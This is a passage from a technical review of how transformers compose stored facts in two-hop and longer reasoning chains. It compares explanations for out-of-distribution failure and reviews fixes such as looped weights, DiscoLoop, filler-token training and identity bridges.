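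which is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction. They define a similar alignment score that compares the vectors from OOD facts with the same average $c_b$. Cohesion rises together with accuracy on II queries. Alignment rises later, together with accuracy on OI queries.

So the upper layers learn to look up facts about Michelle from the kind of vector that ID facts produce. An OOD fact that leads to her becomes useful as a first hop once its vector is similar enough to those. Zhang and colleagues support this with an intervention that replaces a layer-5 vector with another for the same bridge entity. Vectors from ID facts begin to preserve the right answer as II accuracy rises, and vectors from OOD facts begin to do so later, as OI accuracy rises.

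Similar vectors alone do not ensure correct answers. When Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same data, its accuracy on II queries did not rise in step with cohesion. They think the larger model formed consistent vectors early but still had to learn the second lookup. On OI queries, where the model has already learned the second lookup, accuracy followed the alignment score closely in both models.

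The alignment also depends on the rest of the training data. OI accuracy rose with 80% ID facts but stayed low with 50% or 30%. Ye and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to ID facts no longer dominating. But they held φ constant, so a smaller share of ID facts also meant fewer two-hop training examples, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

### What happens without the atomic facts

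Ye and colleagues compared a model trained only on two-hop queries with one also trained on the ID atomic facts. They found that the atomic facts speed up learning but are not necessary.

Ye and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the shared vector at the first relation. Training on "Barack, wife" forces that vector into a form from which the model can output Michelle, and training on "Malia, mother" does the same, so both vectors are in a similar form before the model starts to use them for second hops. To test this, they removed some atomic facts, such as (Barack, wife, Michelle), but kept the two-hop queries that depend on them and other atomic facts that lead to Michelle. The model still learned to complete "Barack, wife" correctly, at about the same time as it began to answer new II queries.

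The result was different when they removed *all* the ID atomic facts and kept only the OOD ones. At first the model could complete some of the missing ID facts, but it lost this ability while its accuracy on II queries kept rising. It had evidently started using vectors that work for the second lookup but no longer produce the bridge entity as an output. A model can therefore use a bridge entity that the logit lens does not detect.

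This model also never learned to answer OI queries, even though its training data included every OOD fact. Ye and colleagues conclude that OOD facts work as a first hop only because ID atomic facts bring the vectors into a common form. They call the success on OI queries illusory, which seems too harsh, because the model does combine an OOD fact with another fact correctly, and Zhang and colleagues' swaps indicate that it uses the bridge entity to do so. A better conclusion is that this ability depends on the training data and tells us little about whether the same fact will work as a second hop.

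### What single facts teach the upper layers

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on IO and OO queries to what the upper layers learn when the model trains on atomic facts. For "Michelle, born", the lower layers look up the answer, and by layer 5 the vector at "born" already represents 1964. The upper layers only have to map this vector to the output. For "Barack, wife, born", the layer-5 vector at "born" represents only the relation, and the upper layers have to combine it with the bridge entity, Michelle, to find the year. Training on the atomic fact doesn't train them to do this.

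They test this by checking how simple the work of the upper layers is. For each layer ℓ, they fit a single matrix $W$ that predicts the final vector at the last relation from the vector at layer ℓ:

$$h^{8} \approx W h^{\ell}.$$

The prediction from layer 5 is almost perfect on atomic facts held out from the fitting. On two-hop queries, it is much worse at layer 5 and improves over the following layers.

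The result for atomic facts indicates that the upper layers do little more than translate. For two-hop queries, the layer-5 vector at "born" doesn't yet contain Michelle, who is represented at "wife", so no function of that vector alone, linear or not, could give the right year. The poor fit therefore confirms that information arrives from another position after layer 5, but it is weaker evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the upper layers perform a non-linear operation.

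Zhang and colleagues test this more directly by blocking attention from the last relation to the token before it, three consecutive layers at a time. For atomic facts, where that token is the subject, blocking the lower layers sharply reduces accuracy, and blocking layers 6 to 8 has little effect. For two-hop queries, where that token is the first relation, blocking the lower layers has almost no effect, and blocking layers 6 to 8 brings accuracy close to zero. So the model looks up the same kind of fact in different layers, depending on whether the fact's subject appears in the input or the model has to work it out.

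They then retrain only layers 6 to 8. From two-hop training queries, they collect the layer-5 vectors that represent each entity and relation. For every OOD fact, they feed the vectors for its subject and relation into layer 6 and train the upper layers to output the right answer. For example, given the vectors for Michelle and "born", the upper layers learn to output 1964. Between rounds, they continue ordinary training so that the model keeps its existing abilities.

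Accuracy on IO and OO queries improves substantially after 7,750 extra training steps, whereas 3.5 million steps of ordinary training had no such effect. The extra training never includes a two-hop query with an OOD fact, but it gives the upper layers exactly the input they would receive in the second half of such a query. The experiment is good evidence that the fault lies in the upper layers and that the first hop needs no repair. Zhang and colleagues present the result as confirming their diagnosis, but the extra training would work equally well if the upper layers were simply missing the facts, because it puts those facts there.

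### Whether the two explanations differ

The idea that the upper layers map rather than look up can only be true of individual facts, because the same layers look up the second fact on every II query. Training on (Michelle, born, 1964) only as a standalone fact teaches the upper layers to pass on 1964, not to find it from Michelle. Wang and colleagues would describe the outcome as a fact missing from the upper layers. On this reading, Zhang and colleagues explain why the third step of the argument holds, and both explanations predict success on II and OI queries and failure on IO and OO queries.

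The upper layers may lack a general skill, such as reading a subject from an internal vector when its fact has only appeared alone, or they may need a separate copy of each fact. Retraining the upper layers on half of the OOD facts and testing them on the other half could distinguish these explanations. If the layers lacked a general skill, the retraining should also help with the other half, whereas if each fact needs its own copy, it should help only with the facts it included.

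Ye and colleagues' removal of selected second hops comes close to this test. Suppose they had removed (Michelle, born, 1964) as a second hop. The upper layers would still have practised with Michelle's other facts and other people's birth years, so they could read the vectors for both Michelle and "born", but they would fail on her birth year. This favours the missing-copy explanation. The failure makes sense in a random network of facts, because nothing else about Michelle could help a model work out the year.

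The circuit can also fail when the upper layers do have a copy of the fact. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues followed each pass through the normal training data with extra training on all atomic facts. They fed the input embeddings of each subject and relation (the vectors that the network assigns to their tokens before the first layer) directly into the upper four layers. Accuracy on IO queries rose to nearly 100%, as the missing-copy explanation predicts. But accuracy was only about 6% on OI queries, compared with over 80% under standard training, and about 4% on OO queries. The upper layers now had every fact, but apparently could not use them when an OOD fact supplied the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues think the extra training interfered with the alignment between vectors from ID and OOD facts. A copy in the upper layers therefore helps only if the bridge entity arrives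 in a form those layers can use.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, draw a similar distinction. They propose that the second hop should reuse the computation that answers atomic facts, and that the bridge entity should enter that computation in the same form as an ordinary input token. In their experiments, a standard eight-layer transformer, which doesn't reuse the computation, never answers more than 1.2% of OOD queries correctly. Neither does a plain looped transformer, which reuses its layers but receives the bridge as an internal vector. This suggests that making the facts available again is not always enough. But both models also answer fewer than a third of new ID queries correctly, and the training data has only two two-hop examples per ID fact, so their OOD failure may partly reflect too little training on composition in general.

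A result from Venuto and Venuto also limits the missing-copy explanation. They repeat atomic facts with a filler token, so that the relation appears where the second relation of a two-hop query would be. Repeating only OOD facts this way does not help. When ID facts are repeated too, a standard transformer learns to answer OOD queries, even though no OOD fact appears in a training chain. A fact can therefore become usable as a second hop without serving as one in training. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the ID facts connect the new format to the second lookup, but their accuracy scores can't confirm this hypothesis about the model's internal workings.

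### The same limit in English sentences

The experiments so far mostly use invented tokens in a fixed order. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) look for the same limit in English. They write short biographies of 100,000 fictional people, with facts such as birthday, university and employer, and give each person one friend and one enemy. A typical two-hop question is when someone's friend was born.

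Karmim and colleagues divide the people into two groups of 50,000, with each person's friends and enemies in the same group as that person. The training text contains biographies of everyone, but only people in the first group appear in sentences that combine two facts. They train a separate model from scratch for each of nine versions of these sentences. They then fine-tune the models on questions about three quarters of the people in the first group, and test them on the remaining quarter and on the second group.

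Without any extra text, a model fine-tuned on single-fact questions correctly answers 97% of such questions about the never-combined group, but only 1% of two-hop questions. The best of the nine versions of the extra text raises two-hop accuracy to 76% for the people held back from the combined group, but accuracy for the never-combined group stays at 1 or 2% with every version. Without extra text, models with 124 million to 774 million parameters all score 1% on two-hop questions about the never-combined group. A Llama-style model similar in size to the smallest of these has the same accuracy gap between the groups.

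Some kinds of extra text also make the models forget single facts about the never-combined group. In one version, the models answer only 40% of single-fact questions about this group correctly, which could by itself lower two-hop accuracy. Karmim and colleagues therefore also measure two-hop accuracy on only the cases where the model answers both single-fact questions correctly. In those cases, accuracy for the never-combined group is 0% in every version.

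Extra text that names the bridge entity, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", leaves two-hop accuracy at 2% even for people in the combined group, while text that omits her name raises it to 54%. We would expect this if the second lookup has to be trained separately. When Delia's name is in the text, the model can complete the sentence from the ordinary fact about her, without starting from a bridge entity it found internally.

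These results show less about composition than the symbolic experiments do. The extra text covers the whole combined group, including people whom the fine-tuning leaves out. A model could therefore answer a question about where Marcus's friend was born by recalling the sentence "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford", without looking up Delia. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learn associations specific to each person rather than a reusable method. Accuracy on three-hop questions, which the extra text never covers, stays at 1 or 2% for both groups.

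Karmim and colleagues' test also can't show which hop fails. People in the never-combined group appear in no two-hop sentence, so every question about them is an extreme kind of OO query. In Ye and colleagues' network, nearly every entity also appears in many ID facts, and these facts bring the vectors from OOD facts into a usable form. The never-combined people have no such facts, so even the first hop might not produce a vector that the rest of the model can use.

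## Changes that repair the second step

According to the missing-copy explanation, the second hop fails on OOD facts because the upper layers have their own weights and nothing in the training data requires those weights to store the facts. Removing either condition should repair the second hop. Some researchers change only the architecture, and others change only the data.

### Using the same weights twice

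When Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four, their model eventually learned to answer OOD queries, though only after very long training. The model does as much computation as before and trains on the same data, but any fact its lower half has learned is now also in its upper half.

Zhang and colleagues made the same change at φ = 7.2 and tested each hop separately. They also tried a Llama-style transformer, which has more modern components than GPT-2, and real facts about people, places and other entities from Wikidata5M, a large database. The table gives the accuracy of each looped model.

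| Model and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, random network | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Llama-style, random network | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT-style, Wikidata5M | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama-style, Wikidata5M | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

The IO column tests the diagnosis most directly, because only the second hop uses an OOD fact. The looped GPT-style model reached 0.97 within 1.2 million steps, whereas the standard one stayed near zero in a run almost three times as long. We would expect this result if the facts were missing from the upper layers.

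The OO scores are lower than you would expect from the other columns. If errors on the two hops were independent, the GPT-style model on the random network would score about 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94 on OO queries, and the Llama-style model about 0.82. They actually score 0.84 and 0.54, and both Wikidata5M models also score below their estimates. A bridge entity supplied by an OOD fact seems harder to combine with another OOD fact than with an ID one.

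The exact OO figure is uncertain because elsewhere in the paper Zhang and colleagues report the shared-weight model's accuracy as 80% on OI queries and 60% on OO queries, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The number of layers may account for part of it, since deeper looped models generalized better in their tests and a four-layer one reached about 10% on OO queries.

Zhang and colleagues used real facts from Wikidata5M, but with an artificially high ratio of two-hop examples to facts. They selected the 100 best-connected people in the database and everything linked to them, which gave about 16,000 atomic facts, and then sampled two-hop examples to reach φ = 7.2, compared with the ratio of about 0.5 they cite for an existing dataset of multi-hop questions. They also limited how often any one answer could follow a given pair of relations, so that the model couldn't guess the answer from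 the relations alone. The result shows that looping works on real facts when many of them appear in two-hop examples, which is rarely the case in ordinary text.

### The form in which the bridge entity arrives

Shared weights help only if they can recognize the bridge entity the second time they run. For the input "Michelle, born", layer 1 receives the embedding of the token Michelle. For the input "Barack, wife, born", the same weights run again as layer 5 and receive a vector that the earlier layers computed at "wife".

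Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the two cases are by computing the cosine similarity between the vector at "wife" after layer 5 and the vector at "Michelle" after layer 1. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged −0.003 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. For the second relation, "born", it rose from 0.31 to 0.85. They found the same pattern when the second hop used an OOD fact.

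The training objective does not directly reward this similarity. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the shared weights, which have to process both vectors. These weights have already been trained on atomic facts to retrieve facts about Michelle from her token, so they can retrieve the same facts from an internal vector that resembles the token, including facts that never appeared in a two-hop example.

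The standard model answers ID queries perfectly despite its low similarity, because its upper layers have learned to decode the bridge entity from a format specific to those layers. Similarity to the input matters only if the model has to reuse what it learned from input tokens. It is also unclear how much of the 0.81 is specific to Michelle, since two outputs of the same layer may have a lot in common whatever the entity. Comparing the vectors of different entities would show how much is.

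Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates the storage of facts from the format of the bridge. They tried to give a standard model the abilities of a looped one without sharing weights. They trained the lower four layers and the upper four layers separately on every atomic fact, each time starting from the token embeddings, so both halves learned all the facts. They trained the whole network only on two-hop queries.

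Accuracy was high on IO queries but only 25% on OI queries and 15% on OO queries. This is about four times the accuracy of their earlier attempt, which trained only the upper layers in this way and kept atomic facts in the ordinary training data, but it is still far below the looped model's. Sharing weights therefore seems to put the bridge entity in a readable form more reliably than training two separate copies does.

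### More passes and longer chains

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, use a block of four layers and apply it R times:

$$h^{(r+1)} = f_\theta(h^{(r)}), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1.$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the embedded input and $f_\theta$ is the whole block. The network is the same size as Wang and colleagues' and is trained on the same number of two-hop examples. With R = 1 the model is an ordinary four-layer transformer and fails on every OOD query, but with R = 2 it begins to answer them. An eight-layer transformer with separate weights does as much computation as the R = 2 model but still scores zero, so the improvement comes from sharing the weights, not from the extra depth.

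Increasing the number of passes, R, from 2 to 4 speeds up learning. The model with R = 4 reaches its final OOD accuracy after about 2,000 epochs, compared with about 7,000 for R = 2, and it also takes less wall-clock time.

Training goes through three stages. The model first fits its training data, then learns to answer new ID queries, and begins to answer OOD queries only once its ID accuracy is almost perfect. The logit lens shows matching stages inside the R = 2 model. In the first, the answer is readable but the bridge entity is not, which suggests memorization. In the second, the bridge entity becomes readable and the right answer appears in later layers, but only for ID queries. In the third, the same happens for OOD queries.

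Kohli and colleagues explain the standard model's failure slightly differently. In their eight-layer model, the bridge entity for an OOD query becomes readable only at layer 7 or later, which they conclude is too late for the second lookup. Late arrival can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues could read the bridge at layer 5 on OOD queries. Zhang and colleagues' standard model also answers over 80% of OI queries, in which an OOD fact has to supply the bridge in time for the second lookup.

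A looped model can also run for more passes than it did in training, so Kohli and colleagues tested whether this lets it follow longer chains. They used a network of 200 entities and 10 relations and a curriculum that adds longer chains one hop at a time. A model trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops, and one trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16. With the same number of passes as in training, neither could follow much longer chains. With more passes, the model trained with six handled chains of up to 17 hops, and the model trained with eight handled up to 24.

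The second model had also seen longer chains in training, so Kohli and colleagues repeated the test with models that had all trained on chains of up to 12 hops. The six-pass model then extended to 14 hops and the eight-pass model to 19. Another model, whose number of passes varied at random between two and eight, also reached 19. Extra passes gave no such benefit to models trained with four or fewer passes. Standard transformers with 8, 16 and 24 layers did not extend to longer chains.

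These numbers are good evidence that the looped models learn a step they can repeat, but one pass can cover more than one hop. A 16-hop chain gets eight passes through four layers, so each pass has to cover about two hops on average, with two layers per hop.

An earlier version of the experiment gave much more impressive results, but they turned out to be wrong. Models trained on chains of up to 40 hops scored well even at 80. Kohli and colleagues then used activation patching on a 60-hop query and found that only the last few relations had much effect on the answer. The random network made this shortcut possible. If a relation leads from two people to the same person, the chain's answer no longer depends on which of the two it passed through. Over many hops, more and more starting points merge this way, until the last few relations nearly determine the answer.

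To remove the shortcut, they made every relation a permutation, so that it never maps two entities to the same one. Different starting points then can't merge, and the model has to use the whole chain. The results for 17, 19 and 24 hops come from this corrected version.

Running more passes helps only up to a point. Kohli and colleagues track the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The gap grows with each pass, reaches a peak and then shrinks, which they call overthinking. The peak is lower for longer chains, so the queries that need the most passes start the decline with the smallest margin. Varying the number of passes during training slows the decline. Feeding the original input back in at every pass, which had helped in earlier work on other tasks, did not solve the problem here.

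Stopping at the right time is therefore important. An existing rule stops the model when its output barely changes from one pass to the next, but Kohli and colleagues found that the output can be stable while probability is still spread across several answers. They also require low entropy, meaning that probability is concentrated on few answers, which gives higher accuracy.

Success on long chains also depends on the initial weights. Kohli and colleagues set certain weights to zero so that each block initially passes its input on unchanged. With the usual random values, five runs of the same five-pass model behaved very differently from one another. Some gained from extra passes, others didn't, and several got worse with too many. Sharing weights therefore makes repeated reasoning possible but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it.

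### When sharing weights is not enough

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *DiscoLoop* that a looped model can still fail when it has every fact it needs. They built two separate networks, each with 500 entities and 5,000 atomic facts, that shared 50 relations. The model trained on all the atomic facts from both networks, but its 10,000 two-hop examples came only from the first. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used two-hop queries from the second.

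This is a harder test than the one Kohli and colleagues use. When the OOD facts are 5% of a single network, Michelle may be the bridge entity in many training queries even if her birth year is an OOD fact, so the second pass is trained on the vector that represents her. In Fu and colleagues' second network, no entity is a bridge in training. There are also fewer examples to learn from, since φ is 2, compared with 7.2 in the experiments by Zhang and Kohli and their colleagues.

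A plain looped model with two passes fitted all its training data but correctly answered only 71.1% of new ID queries and 8.3% of OOD queries. Fu and colleagues found that the model could recall every atomic fact in a single pass. After the first pass on a two-hop query, the output matrix assigned a probability of almost 1 to the correct bridge entity, even on OOD queries. The first hop therefore worked, and the second pass used the same weights, which contained the fact needed for the second hop.

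What remained was the form of the bridge entity. Its vector after the first pass had a cosine similarity of only 0.33 with the token's embedding on ID queries and 0.27 on OOD queries. To test whether this was the obstacle, Fu and colleagues changed the vector at the first relation between the two passes and left all the weights alone. They found the token $b_{\max}$ that the vector $h$ favoured most and mixed in its normalized embedding $E$:

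$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}(E[b_{\max}]).$$

With α = 0.1, OOD accuracy rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α at about 0.5, accuracy was close to 100% on both ID and OOD queries.

This intervention is stronger evidence than a comparison of cosine similarities because it changes only the form of the bridge entity. It uses the model's own best guess at the bridge, not the correct bridge or the correct answer. The model could already do both lookups, but they failed to connect because the second pass couldn't properly use the first pass's output. The similarity scores alone would not have shown this, since the small difference between 0.33 and 0.27 hardly explains the large one between 71.1% and 8.3%.

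The result also fits the failure of Zhang and Chen's plain looped model, which was trained on equally few two-hop examples. With more examples, as in Zhang and colleagues' looped model, training alone seems to bring the two forms together.

DiscoLoop builds this correction into the architecture. After each pass except the last, it converts every vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, averages the token embeddings with those probabilities as weights, and adds the result to the original vector:

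$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}\Big(\sum_v p_v(h)\,E[v]\Big).$$

If the vector clearly represents Michelle, the sum is close to her token's embedding. This resembles chain of thought, where the model writes "Michelle" and reads it back in, except that here the model also keeps the original vector and outputs no text.

DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy on both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) queries in the two-network test, and most of the improvement came around the 500th pass through the data. A standard transformer with the same amount of computation stayed below 20% on ID queries and near zero on OOD queries.

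Accuracy after each pass also shows when the model stops relying on memorized answers. Early in training, a single pass is enough to answer all the two-hop training queries, so the model must have stored their answers directly. Later, the model needs its second pass to answer these queries. Its accuracy on them after one pass falls towards zero just as its accuracy on new queries jumps. The plain looped model goes through the same change, but later and less sharply.

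Fu and colleagues found a similar advantage in English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie", with about 95% accuracy on OOD queries. This also held for questions that mention the relations in the opposite order, where the plain looped model did especially badly. When they pretrained models with 440 million parameters on ordinary text, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for plain looping. The gain is small, and these benchmarks don't isolate two-hop reasoning.

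### Showing facts in the second-hop position

Venuto and Venuto use a standard transformer and change only the training data, repeating every atomic fact with a filler token. The last row shows the format.

| Training example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact | Michelle | born | | 1964 |
| Two-hop query | Barack | wife | born | 1964 |
| Atomic fact with filler | filler | Michelle | born | 1964 |

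In the two-hop query, the model has to infer Michelle at position 2 and combine her with "born" at position 3. The filler shifts the atomic fact one position later, so that its tokens "Michelle" and "born" also occupy positions 2 and 3.

Their main experiments use a small knowledge graph of 200 entities and 20 relations, with φ = 12.6. Each entity has one fact for every relation, which gives 4,000 atomic facts. There are about 48,000 two-hop training examples, roughly two thirds of the possible ID queries. With the filler examples, OOD accuracy rises after a long delay and eventually reaches 100%.

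Venuto and Venuto then remove one part of the data at a time:

- Without the filler examples for ID facts, the model fails on OOD queries.
- With filler examples for all ID facts but only some OOD facts, it answers only some of the OOD queries.
- With all the filler examples but no two-hop queries, it fails on both ID and OOD queries.

The missing-copy explanation doesn't obviously predict that the filler examples would help. In "filler, Michelle, born", Michelle is an ordinary input token, so the lower layers could look up 1964 as they do for any atomic fact, and training would still not push the upper layers to store it.

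A possible explanation starts with the ID facts, which two-hop training already forces the upper layers to store for use at position 3. When these facts also appear after the filler, the model could learn to look them up in those layers. It might then look up OOD facts after the filler there too, which would force the upper layers to store them. This would explain the first ablation, because without ID facts in the new format, nothing would connect the format to the upper layers.

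One could test this explanation by blocking attention from "born" to Michelle in different layers, as Zhang and colleagues did for ordinary atomic facts. If it is right, blocking the upper layers should cause wrong answers on the filler examples but have little effect on the same facts without the filler.

The evidence is weaker on a network as large as Wang and colleagues'. With all the filler examples, OOD accuracy rises but doesn't reach 100% within the same number of training steps. Venuto and Venuto expect it would with more training, but they lacked the computing resources to check. Leaving out the ID filler examples again prevents OOD generalization. Leaving out some of the OOD ones, which only reduced accuracy in the small network, now seems to prevent it too. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the larger network's lower density may be responsible, or that generalization is only delayed.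 They did not repeat the ablation without two-hop queries on the larger network.

### Training each bridge entity to repeat itself

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, propose an even smaller change to the data. For each bridge entity, they add an example, called an identity bridge, in which the entity is both the input and the correct output. For instance, the input "Michelle" has the output "Michelle". The rest of the training data contains only atomic facts, with no two-hop queries.

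Their explanation is that a model can learn "Barack, wife" and "Michelle, born" as two unrelated tasks, without treating Michelle the answer and Michelle the input as the same thing. To test this, they replaced "Michelle" in the query "Michelle, born" with the vector at "wife". Without identity bridges, the patched model completely failed to answer for OOD relations.

With identity bridges, a GPT-2-style model answered nearly all two-hop queries in the simplest version of the task. But Lin, Chen and Xu argue that it did so with a shortcut. Their evidence comes from a much simpler model that also succeeds, although it has no way to perform one step after another. This model adds up a separate score from each token in the query. If $S(x, y)$ is the score that token $x$ gives to output $y$, then the total for 1964 is

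$$S(\text{Barack}, 1964) + S(\text{wife}, 1964) + S(\text{born}, 1964).$$

The relations mainly determine whether the answer is a person or a year. The correct year can therefore come out on top only if Barack himself has a high score for 1964. The training data never pairs the two, so this score has to come from somewhere else:

1. To answer "Michelle, born", the model needs a high score from Michelle to 1964.
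2. The identity bridge also requires a high score from Michelle to Michelle.
3. To answer "Barack, wife", it needs a high score from Barack to Michelle.
4. Michelle and Barack now both favour Michelle, so the model can save effort by giving them similar scores throughout. Barack then also favours 1964.

Without the identity bridge, training does not teach the model to give Michelle a high score when Michelle is the input, and the two sets of scores have nothing in common that the model can reuse.

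The last step relies on a known tendency of gradient descent, the usual training method. In this simple model it favours a score table $W$ with a small nuclear norm (the sum of the table's singular values), which rewards rows that reuse a few common patterns. In the limit, training solves

$$\min_W \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\rVert_*^2$$

on the condition that the right answer to each training example beats every other answer by at least 1. For the case with one relation per hop and a large number of entities, Lin, Chen and Xu prove that this solution gives the highest score to the correct answer for every two-hop query. Without identity bridges, they prove that it gets every such query wrong.

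Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) reach a similar account in *Feature Resemblance* by studying analogy, in which a model that knows two entities share one property concludes that they share another. Their model has one attention step followed by a linear layer. Suppose it learns that A and B share a property and that B also has a property C. They prove that joint training on these facts can lead the model to assign C to A in every case, because it comes to represent A and B by nearly identical vectors. The proof assumes very large embeddings, small initial weights, a small learning rate and training data in which the shared properties appear often enough. They also show that if the model learns the facts in sequence, it has to learn the similarity before the additional property.

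Xu and colleagues describe two-hop reasoning with identity bridges as this kind of analogy. The inputs "Barack, wife" and "Michelle" both produce the output "Michelle", so the model represents Barack and Michelle similarly, and properties it learned for Michelle transfer to Barack. Xu and colleagues point out that an analogy can be false and that they measure only whether a property transfers.

If Barack inherits 1964 from Michelle through this shortcut, a model should also be inclined to give 1964 as his own year of birth. Lin, Chen and Xu couldn't detect this mistake in their synthetic data, because the entities that start a chain never have second-hop facts of their own. But they found a very similar mistake in pretrained models that they trained further on single facts. The models that learned to answer a two-hop question about where a novel's author was born also became more likely to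 give that city when asked where the *novel* was born.

The shortcut works less well when each person has several possible answers. Lin, Chen and Xu increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine and kept a single second-hop relation. With nine relations, Barack might lead to nine different years, through his wife, mother, boss and so on. A direct link from Barack to each year doesn't show which year belongs to which relation, and separate scores for "wife" and "mother" can't either, because they are the same for everyone. Accuracy fell steadily for the simple model, GPT-2, and transformers in the style of Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. The similar decline suggests, but doesn't prove, that standard transformers use much the same shortcut.

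Stronger weight decay or smaller initial weights recovered much of the lost accuracy. In those models, the vector for "Barack, wife" also moved closer to the vector for Michelle over successive layers. These models may therefore use the bridge entity to some extent. The shortcut explanation applies mainly to identity bridges under standard training.

Venuto and Venuto tried identity bridges on their small network, also without any two-hop queries in training. The model fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored zero on both ID and OOD queries. They call this an adaptation rather than an exact replication, since the task is much harder. Their network has 20 relations that can appear in either hop, so each entity begins about 400 two-hop queries, and the answers include most of the 200 entities. Knowing which entities are linked to Barack therefore barely helps in choosing the right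 one. Every entity also has facts of its own, which would conflict with any it inherited. The shortcut account therefore predicts this failure, which doesn't cast doubt on the original result for simpler tasks.

### Whether the fault is in the architecture or the data

Venuto and Venuto conclude that the failure on OOD facts is not a fundamental limit of the architecture. Their small network supports this, because it shows that ordinary training of a standard transformer can produce weights that answer every OOD query. But the looped models show that the original data is enough for a different architecture. As the missing-copy explanation holds, the failure comes from combining separate weights with data in which some facts appear in only one position.

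However, the two repairs have different drawbacks. Filler examples require repeating every fact in the right position. For two hops this only doubles the number of atomic examples, which adds far fewer examples than including all the two-hop queries, but longer chains might require another copy for each extra position. It's also unclear what the equivalent would be in ordinary text, where facts have no fixed position. A looped model can learn a fact from its usual form and use it at either hop, but it needs enough two-hop examples, or a correction like DiscoLoop's, before it can read its own bridge entities.

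Whether the filler method produces systematic generalization depends on how strict the definition is. Kohli and colleagues use the term for combining facts that never appeared in any combination during training. Venuto and Venuto's model succeeds by this definition, since its OOD facts appear only one at a time in training. The ablations also show that the added examples don't just teach the answers. The model needs two-hop queries about ID facts to learn how to combine facts at all, and it then applies this skill to OOD facts.

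A stricter definition would require that a fact learned in one position also works in another, just as a person who learns Michelle's birth year can use it in any question. The filler method does not test this, because it shows each fact in both positions. When Venuto and Venuto showed only some of the OOD facts with the filler, accuracy on the rest was partial in the small network and near zero in the large one. The looped models were trained without this help, so Zhang and colleagues' 0.97 on IO queries is better evidence of systematic generalization than Venuto and Venuto's 100%.

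## Chains of three and four facts

A two-hop query has only one intermediate result, and each further hop adds another. Yao and colleagues trained models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops to learn whether each further hop uses more layers and how much more training data it needs.

The larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations, such as instructor, teacher and advisor. The people form five tiers of 100. Everyone below the top tier has one fact per relation, each linking them to a random person in the tier above. Each question starts with someone in the bottom tier and moves up one tier per hop, so the answer to a four-hop question is in the top tier. A smaller dataset has 250 people and 10 relations.

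The training text contains a profile listing all of each person's facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and a random sample of questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model is a 12-layer transformer that differs from GPT-2 mainly in how it encodes word order. It has to name the right person immediately after "Answer:". The test questions are new but combine facts that also appear in training questions, so the test is in-distribution (ID).

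The tiers also fix the role of each fact, unlike the random networks in the two-hop experiments. A fact about someone in the bottom tier is always the first hop, and a fact about someone in the next tier is always the second. The questions never require the same fact at two different steps, so the missing copies that caused the earlier OOD failures can't cause failures here. This isolates the effect of chain length, but the results don't show whether a model can use a fact at whatever step it comes up.

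### How much data each extra hop needs

On the larger dataset, Yao and colleagues' base budget is 20,000 two-hop questions, half of all possible ones. With the same number of three-hop or four-hop questions, accuracy is only 2.5% and 2.0%, respectively, while guessing would score 1%. They therefore try budgets up to 100 times the base, and count a task as learned when average accuracy over three runs exceeds 80%. The table gives the smallest budget that met this threshold for each task.

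| Dataset | Hops | Budget | Training questions | Share of possible questions | Accuracy | Accuracy at the next lower budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 | ×1 | 20,000 | 50% of 40,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
| Large | 3 | ×10 | 200,000 | 25% of 800,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% (×5) |
| Large | 4 | ×100 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% of 16 million | 100% | 6.3% (×50) |
| Small | 2 | ×1 | 4,000 | 80% of 5,000 | 99.8% | not tested |
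| Small | 3 | ×5 | 20,000 | 40% of 50,000 | 99.9% | 12.6% (×2) |
| Small | 4 | ×20 | 80,000 | 16% of 500,000 | 96.4% | 9.2% (×10) |

Yao and colleagues conclude that the data requirement grows exponentially with the number of hops, k. On the larger dataset, it appears to rise tenfold with each hop, but they tested widely spaced amounts of data. The four-hop threshold could be anywhere between 1 and 2 million questions, and the three-hop threshold between 100,000 and 200,000, so the true factor between them could be from 5 to 20. The two-hop threshold may also be well below 20,000, the smallest amount they tried. Growth with the seventh power of k would also fit these results, with thresholds at about 9,400, 160,000 and 1.2 million. Three values of k are too few to distinguish such a curve from an exponential one.

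The thresholds also depend on how long training lasts. Yao and colleagues stopped training after 20,000 steps, or 40,000 for four hops on the larger dataset, whereas the two-hop model of Wang, Yue and colleagues took about 700,000 steps to generalize fully. Less data can mean slower learning. One three-hop run with the ×20 budget reached 100% accuracy by step 5,000, when a run with the ×10 budget was still at about 10%. Some of the failed runs might therefore have succeeded with much longer training.

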